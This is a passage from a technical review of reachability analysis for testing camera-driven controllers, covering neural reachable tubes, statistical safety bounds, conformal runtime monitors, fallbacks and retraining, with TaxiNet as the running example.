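Inspecting the tube by eye works well with three state variables. The aircraft's tube consists of 101 slices, one for each downtrack position, and each slice is a plot of position against heading that a person can compare with its neighbours. The indoor robot's tube has a separate floor plan for every combination of heading, speed and rate of turn, which makes 9,261 plans for a single goal, more than anyone will look at. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore describe the failures that stood out in the plans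 they examined, and readers can't tell from their results which causes are the most common.

People also tend to suspect things that would confuse a person, such as a stray line or a pane of glass. The white wall was less obvious, and only the comparison with other walls and the training data suggested that its colour mattered. A network may also respond to textures or faint shadows that no one would think to cover up. Chakraborty and Bansal propose automating this step with generative models or clustering, which groups similar images. Clustering could at least reduce thousands of images to a few dozen groups, but someone would still have to edit the images and rerun the robot to find out whether a group's shared feature causes the failures.

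## From 2024: learning the reachable tube with a neural network

Each grid tube for TaxiNet describes one runway under one set of conditions, and every new condition needs another million images. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid with a neural network that takes the time of day, the cloud cover and the aircraft's state as inputs. They trained it with the method from *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020), which was meant for systems with too many state variables for a grid.

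### Training on violations of the equation

In DeepReach, a network V_θ(x, t) with weights θ takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of the value function. Networks usually learn from correct answers, but here those would have to come from the grid computation that is too large to run. Bansal and Tomlin train on the HJ equation instead, because checking whether a function satisfies an equation doesn't require knowing the solution. They draw random states and times, measure how badly V_θ violates the equation at each one, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss

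|V_θ(x, T) − l(x)| + λ·|min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + H, l(x) − V_θ(x, t) }|.

The first term trains the network to match l at the end of the horizon, the only time at which V is known in advance. The second term contains the left side of the HJ equation, which is zero for the true value function. The constant λ balances the two terms. Chakraborty and colleagues print the second term without the absolute value. This must be a mistake, because training could then lower the loss without limit by making the term more and more negative.

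The braking car from the Background illustrates how the second term detects errors. With unlimited time, the car's true value is r − v²/(2a). Suppose a network halved the braking distance and returned r − v²/(4a). At 20 m/s, this estimate would fall at 10 m/s even under full braking, while the true value would stay constant. The second term would therefore be 10λ, and training would correct the estimate without simulating the car.

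The second term isn't enough by itself. A network that returned −1,000 for every state would also satisfy the equation, because a constant has zero slope everywhere and this one lies below l. Bansal and Tomlin therefore train only on the end of the horizon for the first 10,000 steps. Over the next 100,000 steps they gradually add earlier times, so the correct values spread backwards from T, much as in a grid solver.

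The loss contains the slopes of V_θ, so the network has to learn those accurately too. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and its slopes jump from one piece to the next. Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions instead of ReLU because the slope of a sine is another smooth wave. On their first test problem, networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid functions had errors about ten times as large.

That problem was the pursuit game on which Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin had tested their grid solver, with three state variables and a known answer. DeepReach misclassified 0.43 per cent of the volume after 16 hours of training. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same two vehicles by their separate positions and headings, which makes six variables, and got nearly the same accuracy in 17 hours. Extra variables alone therefore don't slow the method much. But the game hadn't changed, so the result doesn't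 show how well the method works on a more complicated tube.

With three vehicles, the problem has nine state variables, and a pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide with each other from positions where each could have escaped the pursuer alone. Combining the tubes for each pair of vehicles misses these positions, but DeepReach found some of them in 20 hours. There is no exact solution to compare against, so the evidence is a set of simulated runs from either side of the computed boundary, which ended as the network predicted.

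### Time of day and cloud as inputs

Chakraborty and colleagues write d for the conditions, so the recorded controller becomes π̂(x, d) and the network becomes V_θ(x, d, t). The times of day were morning, evening and night, and the sky was clear or overcast. The conditions stay fixed during a run, so they add no term to the Hamiltonian, which is still ∇V·f(x, π̂(x, d)), with the gradient taken over the state variables only.

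They sampled about a million states, rendered the image for each, recorded the steering command and trained the network for a 10-second horizon. They did this separately for each of five runways. They also tried a single network for all five, but its training was unstable, which they attribute to how different the runways look. A tester who moves to a new airport therefore has to repeat the sampling and training.

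The network reproduced the main patterns of the earlier grid tubes, including the failures caused by the runway marking at 110 m. Reassuringly, the evening tube was similar to the morning one, even though in the evening the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway in view of the camera. Cloud made little difference either. TaxiNet's software averages and shrinks each image before analysing it, which leaves the clear and overcast images looking much alike.

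The whole computation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 hours for a grid and an estimated 70 days for a million rollouts. Training took only two of the 15 hours, and most of the rest went to rendering images and running TaxiNet on them.

The network saves little over the grid. The problem has five dimensions, but the time of day and the cloud cover don't change during a run, so a grid can treat it as six separate problems with three variables each. Once the images exist, the graphics-card solver that Lin, Pinto and Bansal used in 2025 could solve all six in about 12 seconds. The network can therefore save time only by needing fewer images. A million samples over six conditions is about 170,000 per condition, roughly the number on a grid with 55 points per axis. The 2022 study used 101 points per axis. A fair test would give a grid and a network the same number of images and compare both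 tubes with rollouts.

The network should have a larger advantage for conditions that vary continuously, such as fog density and the height of the sun. A grid would need many settings of each, while a network can train on random combinations. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this with their six combinations.

### Dangerous states marked as safe

As with the camera models, one rollout reveals a false alarm in a learned tube, but a failure goes undetected if the network marks its starting state as safe.

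A low training loss doesn't rule out hidden failures. The loss measures how far V_θ is from satisfying the equation at the sampled points, and small violations can add up along a trajectory. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) shows that if V_θ never exceeds l and the violation is at most δ everywhere, V_θ can overstate the true value by up to δ times the horizon. With a violation of 0.05 m/s and a horizon of 10 seconds, that is up to 50 cm, so a state with a computed margin of 40 cm could still lead to a crash.

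For some problems the error is also biased in one direction. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, study robots that choose their own actions and face no disturbance. Functions other than the true value function can satisfy the equation everywhere except at their kinks, which random samples almost never hit. Jang and Xiao prove that every such function lies on or above the true value, so any error makes the robot look safer than it is.

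The proof depends on the maximum over actions in the Hamiltonian. When a tester fixes the controller, this maximum disappears and the Hamiltonian becomes linear in the slopes. The same argument then works in both directions, as long as the closed loop responds smoothly to changes in the state. The TaxiNet tube shouldn't have this bias, but it can still have ordinary fitting errors of either kind.

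### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

The simplest check ignores how the network works. The tester draws N random starts from the states that the network marks as safe, runs the robot from each and counts the failures, k. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, turn this count into a bound ε on the share of these states that are unsafe. The bound is the smallest ε for which

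Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. The tester chooses β, the accepted risk that an unusually lucky sample makes the bound wrong.

If no run fails, only the first term of the sum remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. With 3,000 runs and β = 0.05,

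ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of the starts lead to failure. If one start in a thousand led to failure, 3,000 runs would all succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. One failure raises the bound to 0.16 per cent, and five raise it to 0.35 per cent.

Lin and Bansal derive the formula from *scenario optimisation*, a theory of how often a solution that fits a sample of cases will fail on new ones. They also derive it from *conformal prediction*, which ranks the sampled runs by how close each came to failure. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so if k of N runs failed, the next one is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). For 3,000 runs without a failure, that is 99.97 per cent. This figure is an average over all the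 samples the tester might have drawn. Requiring 95 per cent confidence that the bound holds for the sample actually drawn gives the 0.1 per cent bound again, and Lin and Bansal prove that the two derivations are equivalent.

Their earlier paper, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), could certify only a region in which no sampled run failed, so a few bad states could force the tester to discard a large region. The 2023 method allows some failures but gives a weaker bound. In a problem with three cars and nine state variables, lowering the assured safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

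Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, weighting errors that overstated safety a thousand times as heavily as errors that understated it. For a rocket with six state variables that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network had no region that qualified at 99.99 per cent, but after retraining, a region with a volume of 0.19 qualified.

In these experiments, the vehicles follow the safety policy derived from the learned value function. A tester would run the controller under test instead. The same formula would apply, but the runs would take longer. At six seconds per rollout, 3,000 runs of the camera-driven aircraft take five hours, and the about 3.7 million runs in one of Lin and Bansal's samples would take more than eight months.

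The bound applies only to starts drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose a runway marking causes failures from 0.05 per cent of the states that the network labels safe. A uniform sample of 3,000 starts misses all these states about 22 per cent of the time, and the 0.1 per cent bound is still correct. But if a taxiway joins the runway next to that marking, aircraft may start there every day, and far more than 0.1 per cent of real runs could fail. A tester can also lower the measured failure rate without improving the controller, by widening the range of starts to include more easy ones. And if every sampled run took place in clear weather, the bound doesn't apply to runs in fog.

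The tester also has to choose the region before drawing the sample. Trying many safety thresholds on the same runs and keeping the most favourable one makes a lucky result more likely. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) corrects for this by dividing β by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds and no failures, a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 7,600 runs instead of 3,000.

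In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) obtain a certificate without sampling. They bound the violation of the equation over the whole domain, then use this bound to derive one set that must contain the true tube and another that must lie inside it. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray point out that this doesn't certify the actions a robot would derive from the value function. A tester with a fixed controller doesn't need those actions, but does need a bound on the controller's output at every state. For a camera-driven controller, that again requires a model of the camera.

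### Pushing errors to the cautious side

Two papers from November 2026 change the training so that the remaining errors tend to be false alarms. Both aim for a *subsolution*, a function that satisfies two inequalities instead of the full equation. It never exceeds l, and it never decreases along the robot's trajectory while the robot takes the safest action. If it is positive at the start, it stays positive throughout the run, and so does l, which is at least as large. The robot therefore never enters the failure set, so every state that a true subsolution marks as safe is safe.

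Both papers build the first inequality into the network's output, with slight differences. Givens and colleagues use

V_θ = l(x) − τ·softplus(N_θ(x, τ)),

where τ is the remaining time, N_θ is the raw output of the network and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. Whatever the weights, V_θ equals l when no time remains and lies below l before that.

The second inequality depends on training. Let q = ∂V_θ/∂t + H be the rate at which V_θ changes along the trajectory. The main term of the loss, max(0, μ − q), penalises any q below a small positive margin μ. The margin leaves room for error, since q can fall short of μ and still be positive. This term alone would allow a network that marks every state as dangerous, so Givens and colleagues add a term that keeps V_θ from being lower than necessary. Jang and Xiao instead reward large values of V_θ.

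The margin causes some safe states to be classified as unsafe. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation lies at most μτ below the true value. With a margin of 0.1 m/s and a 10-second horizon, the computed safety distance could be up to 1 m too small. The margin also lets the solution tolerate errors in the dynamics that change H by no more than μ. These results apply to the exact solution, but the trained network can still violate the inequality between samples. Givens and colleagues say that a finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate of the worst violation.

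On systems with up to 13 state variables, the method marked dangerous states as safe least often and had the fewest collisions. The comparison included DeepReach and its variant MADR, which also learns from simulated trajectories.

Jang and Xiao tested a quadrotor with ten state variables flying among spheres. Their single network handles every scene, but they trained DeepReach separately for each one. "Safe states found" is the share of known safe states that the network marks as safe. "Collisions" is the share of runs in which the quadrotor starts from a state marked as safe, follows the network's safety policy and still hits something.

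| Scene | DeepReach, safe states found | DeepReach, collisions | Jang and Xiao, safe states found | Jang and Xiao, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few spheres | 100% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.004% |
| Many spheres | 99.7% | 0.29% | 79.3% | 0.16% |
| Large room | 99.8% | 13.2% | 96.4% | 0.025% |

Where the scenes resemble the training data, the cautious network misses very few safe states. With many spheres it misses a fifth of them, because it takes in at most six obstacles at a time and merges any others into larger ones. A separate experiment with a simulated car isolates the effect of the loss. The network trained on the ordinary equation missed 0.69 per cent of the safe states, compared with 0.89 per cent for the one trained with the subsolution, but it marked some dangerous states as safe and had collisions in up to 0.14 per cent of runs. The subsolution network had neither problem, though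 Jang and Xiao do not claim that it is formally sound.

DeepReach's result in the large room shows why figures for safe control can mislead a tester. All but 0.7 per cent of the states it marked as safe were known to be safe, yet its own policy crashed when started from 13 per cent of them. The network had the sign of V almost entirely right, but the policy follows the slopes of V, which were evidently inaccurate. A tester with a fixed controller doesn't use the slopes to steer, so a tube that is useless for flying the quadrotor could still show accurately where it fails.

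### The limits of dimension in 2026

Grid solvers have become much faster, but their computing time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve a version of the pursuit game in 9 milliseconds with 51 points per axis, and in a tenth of a second with 101. A problem with four variables takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51. They treat four variables as the limit for a robot that recomputes its tube many times a second, and recommend learned approximations beyond that.

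Extending the solver to five variables, with 51 points on the fifth axis, would multiply the 0.22 seconds by at least 51, to about 11 seconds, which is still an acceptable wait for a tester. A grid is still the better choice for a system with up to five state variables and a controller that is quick to query, because it avoids hours of training and a tester can check its accuracy by refining it.

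Another way to save time is to train an operator network, which takes a map of obstacles as input and returns the value function for that map. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray trained one on 250 grid solutions for a wheeled robot with three state variables. Average performance over random maps may be a poor guide to performance on a particular map, so the robot repeats the statistical test with new simulated runs whenever it discovers an obstacle. The method also accounts for disturbances by requiring each run to succeed with extra clearance for how far a disturbance could push the robot, which is about half a metre after eight seconds. But the training data come from a grid, so the grid's limit on dimensions still applies.

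Where a grid is impractical, simulated runs can supply the training data. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) try many sequences of actions from each sampled state and use the best outcome as an approximate label. They then check the learned result with conformal prediction. Labeling would be simpler with a fixed controller and no disturbance, because each state would have only one possible run, and the lowest value of l along that run would be the exact label.

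In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) do not use the slopes of V. For many robots the safest action is an extreme one, such as full left or full right, so their method compares the values that different actions lead to and trains a policy on the best action. The learned safety filter also worked on tracks outside its training data and on a physical model car.

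The table separates the tubes by whose failures they describe.

| Work | State variables, at most | Controller | Check on the learned or computed tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Tomlin | 10 | best possible | known answer for 3 and 6 variables |
| Lin and Bansal | 9 | learned safety policy | statistical bound |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 3, plus 2 conditions | tested camera-driven controller | comparison with grid tubes, example rollouts |
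| Muenprasitivej and Aksaray | 3 | learned recovery policy | statistical bound |
| Weekly and Bayen | 4 | best possible | agreement with another grid solver |
| Jang and Xiao | 10 | learned safety policy | statistical bound |
| Givens and colleagues | 13 | learned safety policy | statistical estimate of the worst violation |

Only Chakraborty and colleagues computed a tube for a controller under test, and their tube has three state variables. The other results are useful to a tester mainly because they approximate the feasible region. Set-based tools handled a larger system with a fixed controller, the 12-variable quadrotor in the 2026 competition, but only for a limited set of starting states and a controller that reads the state directly.

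Lin and Bansal's formula doesn't include the number of state variables, so 3,000 runs without a failure give the same bound whether the system has 3 state variables or 13. In a large system, the hard part is learning a tube accurate enough that the region it marks as safe passes the test and is still large enough to be useful.

For a camera-driven controller, the images set a tighter limit than the equation does. A million samples in five continuous dimensions are about as sparse as a grid with 16 points per axis, or one point every 10 m along the 150 m of runway in the TaxiNet study. A network can interpolate reliably between samples only where the controller's behaviour changes gradually, and the samples could miss a marking that causes controller errors over a few metres of runway.

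## 2023 to 2024: turning discovered failures into monitors and retraining data

A taxiing aircraft needs its true position and heading to check whether it is inside its own reachable tube, but these are the values its camera system gets wrong when it fails. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) therefore trained a second network, the *monitor*, to recognise dangerous situations from the camera image alone, and slowed the aircraft whenever it raised an alarm. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues added a statistical guarantee and used the same failures to retrain TaxiNet.

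### Labelling images from the tube

Once a tube exists, a program can label any number of images without a person looking at them. It draws a random state, renders the image from that state and labels the image a failure if the state lies in the tube. The label describes how a run from that state ends, whether or not TaxiNet misreads that particular image.

Gupta and colleagues computed 12 tubes on a grid, one for each combination of three runways (Grant County, Atlanta and Eielson in Alaska), two times of day (9 a.m. and 9 p.m.) and two sky conditions (clear and overcast). They used 20,000 images from each combination for training, 240,000 in total. They kept two other runways, Newark and San Francisco, and a third time of day, 5 p.m., for testing. The 2024 study kept this design but took its labels from learned tubes.

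The monitor is EfficientNet-B0, an existing image-recognition network that the researchers trained further on these labels. It gives each image I a score σ(I) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means failure is more likely. It learned to flag images of misleading runway markings, which Chakraborty and Bansal had previously found by hand. It also flagged some views of the runway's edge by day but not at night, when lights help TaxiNet find the centreline.

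### Choosing the threshold

The monitor raises the alarm when its score exceeds a cut-off. Chakraborty and colleagues set the cut-off by *class-conditional conformal prediction*, which applies the ranking argument from Lin and Bansal's bound to failure images only. With the conventional cut-off of 0.5, the tester wouldn't know how many failures the monitor would miss.

The tester first collects n failure images that the monitor has not trained on and gives each a score

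s = 1 − σ(I),

which is large when the monitor wrongly considers the image safe. To miss at most a share α of failures, the tester sorts these scores and sets

q̂ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor then raises the alarm whenever σ(I) ≥ 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are 999 failure images and α is 0.005. The formula picks the 995th smallest score as q̂. A new failure image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 99.5 per cent chance that its score is at or below q̂ and the monitor flags it. The expected *recall*, the share of failures that the monitor flags, is therefore at least 1 − α.

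With 40,000 calibration images and a target of 99.5 per cent, q̂ was 0.981, so the monitor raises the alarm at any score of 0.019 or more. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given an expected recall of 98.25 per cent.

The method can work with far fewer images. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, had already used it to tune warning systems for drivers and for robotic grasping with only about 1/α examples. For a target of 99.5 per cent, 199 failure images are enough. The cut-off then depends on the worst score among them, so it can vary a lot between samples.

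The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a monitor that flags every image has perfect recall. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead calibrates on successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures.

The guarantee also covers single images drawn at random from the tube, whereas a taxiing aircraft's camera records a sequence of similar images. The monitor has several chances to detect a failure, but an alarm just before the runway edge comes too late. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a guarantee for whole runs by calibrating on independent error states. If a new run reaches an error state, that state resembles the ones in the calibration data, so the alarm sounds there with the chosen probability. For TaxiNet, a tester could calibrate on one image from each of many failed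 runs, taken at the last moment when braking or steering could still have prevented the failure.

Finally, the labels come from a learned tube that is not itself certified. If the tube marks a dangerous state as safe, the calibration set leaves that state out, and the monitor can miss it without affecting the reported recall.

### Results on five runways

The table gives the 2024 results for the evening, which the training data did not include. Each cell gives the percentage with a cut-off of 0.5, then with the calibrated cut-off. *Accuracy* is the share of all images that the monitor classifies correctly.

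| Runway | In training data | Recall, clear | Recall, overcast | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 98.8 → 99.5 | 96.5 → 98.3 | 95.3 → 90.5 | 96.9 → 94.8 |
| Atlanta | yes | 99.4 → 99.9 | 99.2 → 99.8 | 97.5 → 94.3 | 98.8 → 97.9 |
| Eielson | yes | 98.1 → 99.2 | 97.7 → 98.7 | 99.1 → 98.8 | 99.0 → 98.9 |
| Newark | no | 95.3 → 98.1 | 96.7 → 98.8 | 94.9 → 89.0 | 95.0 → 91.1 |
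| San Francisco | no | 99.4 → 99.9 | 99.7 → 99.9 | 84.8 → 72.3 | 82.1 → 70.1 |

Calibration raised mean recall from 98.0 to 99.2 per cent but lowered mean accuracy from 94.3 to 89.8 per cent. At San Francisco, the monitor catches almost every failure, so nearly all its errors are false alarms, which occur on 28 to 30 per cent of all images. If a quarter of the images there show failures, the monitor flags about four in ten of the safe images.

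The monitor misses 1.9 per cent of failures at Newark under clear skies, almost four times the target. Chakraborty and colleagues write that recall was at least 99.5 per cent on the training runways, but three of the six figures for those runways are lower.

These shortfalls don't contradict the theorem, because the ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new image must be as likely as any calibration image to take each place in the ranking. None of the calibration images were taken in evening light or on either of the held-out runways. One test runway has yellow lines that cause TaxiNet to make errors, and the monitor had never been given images with yellow lines, so it often missed those failures. If the monitor rates failures on a new runway as safer than the calibration failures, more than 0.5 per cent of them fall below the cut-off.

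Chakraborty and colleagues added images from the test conditions to the calibration set. Mean recall rose to 99.5 per cent, but accuracy at San Francisco fell further, to 67 per cent under clear skies and 65 per cent under overcast skies. Accuracy fell on every runway, which suggests that they set one cut-off for all five. San Francisco didn't need a stricter cut-off, because at 0.5 its recall already averaged about 99.5 per cent, with an accuracy of 83 per cent. A separate cut-off for each runway would have avoided many false alarms at San Francisco while catching more failures at Newark.

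A tester can recalibrate for a new runway without computing a new tube, because a rollout also shows whether a starting state leads to failure. If a quarter of these states fail and each rollout takes six seconds, the tester can collect 199 failures in about 80 minutes. The tester still needs an accurate simulation of the new runway.

Other errors clustered near the tube's boundary, where two almost identical images can have different labels. More training images may not help much there, because the difference between the states may be too small to see. Gupta and colleagues suggest giving the monitor several past images instead of one, which would at least show which way the aircraft is moving.

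### Why perception errors make poor labels

Labels from the tube are *system-level* because they depend on what the whole aircraft does next. A simpler alternative would be a *component-level* label, which concerns only the perception network and marks an image as a failure if TaxiNet's estimates are far from the truth.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the two with a pair of rollouts. The aircraft stayed on the runway when it started where TaxiNet's error was above the threshold, but ran off when it started where the error was below it. Raising or lowering the threshold changed which states were mislabeled but still left some mislabeled.

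Under the steering law, a small estimation error can cause a failure when a larger one does not, depending on where the aircraft starts and which way it points. If TaxiNet places the aircraft 4 m to the right of its true position throughout a run, an aircraft that starts on the centreline will steer left until the estimate reads zero, and then taxi 4 m to the left of the line, still 6 m inside the 10 m limit. With perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 9.5 m from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees outwards, drifts to within about 7 cm of the limit before it turns back. If TaxiNet places that aircraft 3 m closer to the centreline than it is, it turns too gently and crosses the limit.

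Position and heading errors can also cancel. The control law adds the weighted estimates of both, so a 1 m position error and an opposite heading error of 1.7 degrees leave the steering almost unchanged. A label based on either error alone would still mark the image as a failure.

The researchers also tried two methods that need no true position. The first trains five copies of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and flags images for which their outputs differ. Near one corner of the state space, all five copies made the same errors with high confidence. Near the centre, their outputs differed for states from which the aircraft was safe. The second method, *Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (SCOD), flags an image if TaxiNet's output depends on its weights in a way that is unusual for the training images. Its flags matched the tube more closely but still missed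 many failures, mainly on the left side of the plot.

The comparison favours the tube because the researchers use the tube as the standard for judging the other labels. They show plots for a few thresholds but don't report recall or accuracy for a monitor trained on any of the other labels. The two rollouts are better evidence because they don't rely on the tube to show what the aircraft did.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about ensembles. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) found that disagreement among five copies of a robot arm's controller predicted failure hardly better than chance, scoring 0.525 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that ensembles forecast most of more than 250 simulated driving failures several seconds ahead. Those failures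 came from adverse driving scenes and deliberately damaged networks. Copies of a network are likely to disagree about unfamiliar scenes, but the arm failed in familiar situations, where the copies tended to produce the same wrong action. An ensemble may therefore be a useful alarm for unfamiliar conditions but a poor one for faults that every copy learns in training.

### Slowing the aircraft

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safer fallback when an alarm is raised. In both studies, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s each time the monitor flags an image, and TaxiNet resumes normal control at the next safe image. For a test case at Grant County, Gupta and colleagues found that this fallback cut the tube from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent of the state space. In the 2024 study, the tube shrank to 14.83 per cent, which is 42 per cent fewer failure states than the original 25.75 per cent.

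A calibrated monitor raises more alarms and slows the aircraft sooner, which may explain the larger reduction in 2024. But both papers report the same starting figure to two decimal places, even though the later one computes tubes with a different method and uses a horizon of 10 seconds instead of 8. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new cut-off.

Slowing down also helps less than the percentages imply. With the monitor, the system processes 25 images a second, so constant alarms reduce the speed by 0.25 m/s every second. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s would then need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. Within a 10-second horizon, it travels 37.5 m, compared with 50 m at constant speed. Some starting states may leave the tube only because the aircraft now reaches the edge after the horizon ends.

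The aircraft model may also overstate the benefit. Its equations calculate the rate of turn from the steering law alone, which is correct at 5 m/s, but a real aircraft's rate of turn at a given wheel angle is proportional to its speed. TaxiNet receives the same image at each position regardless of speed, so a slower real aircraft would follow the same path off the runway and take longer to do so. If the simulation used the equations as printed, its slower aircraft turned more sharply than a real one would. Braking harder at the first alarm would help in either case.

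In 2024 the researchers tried a second fallback, which steers by GPS whenever the monitor raises an alarm. They simulated GPS by adding random errors, typically about 1 m and 1 degree, to the true position and heading. The tube became much smaller, but they give no percentage. If the errors are independent from one moment to the next, they largely average out, whereas a real GPS error can push the aircraft the same way for many seconds.

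Neither fallback is proven to be able to save the aircraft once the alarm sounds. A state in TaxiNet's tube may also be in the fallback's tube, in which case the alarm is correct but the fallback will fail too. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this by restricting the normal controller, at every step, to plans from which a safe fallback remains available. If such a plan exists at the start, the theorem guarantees that one will exist until the monitor fires, and that the fallback will then keep the system within its limits. The guarantee requires a model of the dynamics and a monitor that fires in time, so it does not cover failures the monitor misses.

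### Retraining on the failures

A fallback doesn't correct TaxiNet's mistakes. To do that, Chakraborty and colleagues took images from the unsafe parts of the Grant County tubes, for morning and night under clear skies, and labelled each with the aircraft's true position and heading. They added these to TaxiNet's original training data, duplicating the failure images so that the original images didn't outnumber them, and continued training.

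The tube shrank by 20 per cent. TaxiNet's prediction error also fell by 10 per cent over 125 random trajectories at Atlanta, which supplied none of the new training images. However, the Atlanta tube shrank in one region and grew in another, so the aircraft now fails from some starting states that were previously safe. The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Some rollouts at Atlanta still failed where another runway merges from the right, a feature the new images lacked.

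The study doesn't show that the tube was needed to choose the images. The same number of random images from Grant County, or from near the runway's edges, might have worked just as well. A second tube for perfect estimates, like the one in the 2022 study, would show by what percentage retraining reduced the failures caused by TaxiNet's errors.

Retraining on discovered failures can make the test that found them a poor measure of progress. If the test is a fixed list of failed starts, the network can learn those images and pass without becoming safer elsewhere. Recomputing the tube makes this harder because it covers the whole state space again and reveals new failures, as it did at Atlanta. But at Grant County, the network was retrained on images of the same markings, lights and surroundings, labelled with the correct answers. The 20 per cent reduction there is evidence that the network fits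 that runway better, and the mixed result at Atlanta is the better guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

A tester can keep the test independent of the retraining data by setting aside whole runways, as the researchers did for the monitor, and computing the tubes for those runways only after retraining. If the results lead to another round of retraining, the next test needs new runways, since the old ones have now influenced the network. The monitor also needs updating, because its labels describe the failures of the old TaxiNet.

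Using a second measure also helps. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies learned simulators that predict success for robot actions that actually fail. Retraining lowered the predicted success of failing actions, but also of successful ones, so the drop for failing actions alone overstated the repair. For the same reason, if the TaxiNet tube shrinks, testers should also check that the aircraft still completes its taxiing task.

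*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) provides stronger evidence that targeted retraining can carry over to new conditions. It edits camera images to mimic changes in the surroundings and uses anomaly detection to predict which changes will harm a robot's performance. The evaluation used more than 500 hardware experiments covering 12 kinds of change and two controllers. After retraining on data from the conditions where the method predicted the worst performance, one controller performed two to five times better even in conditions where the team had collected no data. Because the method doesn't compute a tube, it identifies bad conditions but not the states from which the robot fails.

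### Other robots and hardware

For driving, the same group kept the monitor and fallback but no longer used the tube to label data. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) hid cars from recorded Las Vegas traffic and used a rule-based planner to score whether the tested car's plan was still safe. They trained a network called SPARQ on 1.5 million such scenes. It rates about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds and can choose a safer one.

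The researchers compared SPARQ with a forward reachable tube of the hidden car, which rejects any plan that crosses a place the car could reach. Both methods caught 92 per cent of the most dangerous plans, but 72 per cent of SPARQ's alarms for such plans were correct, compared with 35 per cent for the tube, which allows for every possible manoeuvre of the hidden car. SPARQ relies on a separate system to detect that perception has missed something and to estimate where it is. The researchers didn't test SPARQ on a vehicle.

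Several teams have since tried monitors and fallbacks on real robot arms. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a safety filter that stops an arm from spilling a bag or toppling objects. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, extended the filter to situations missing from the training data. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a stack, their filter reduced failures from 41 to 20 per cent, although it intervened in 38 per cent of steps. On a real arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the tower fell less often with their filter than with the earlier one. They calibrate on whole runs because the steps within a run depend on one another. They state that their guarantee covers the detection of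 unfamiliar situations, not the safety of the whole robot.

Other work predicts what a proposed action would do before the robot takes it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on successful and failed runs, then adds a predictor that estimates the risk of the next action. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers a video simulator towards plausible bad outcomes, such as a spill. This raised the share of failures detected from 54 to 94 per cent, and choosing actions that avoid those outcomes raised a robot controller's success rate from 39 to 71 per cent.

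Ahmed and Begum's work on a robot arm that picks up sweets and places objects in a bowl is the closest hardware counterpart to the TaxiNet work. They built a visual copy of the workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They then ran the fixed controller in this copy about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 30 degrees. About 40 per cent of the runs failed. A safety score combined how visible, recognisable and graspable the object was, and for each moment of a run they recorded the lowest score that came later in that run. This is the value function from the Background, measured along sampled runs instead of computed by solving an equation. They trained a network to predict this value from the current state and action. When the prediction turns negative, the robot adjusts its action step by step until the prediction is positive.

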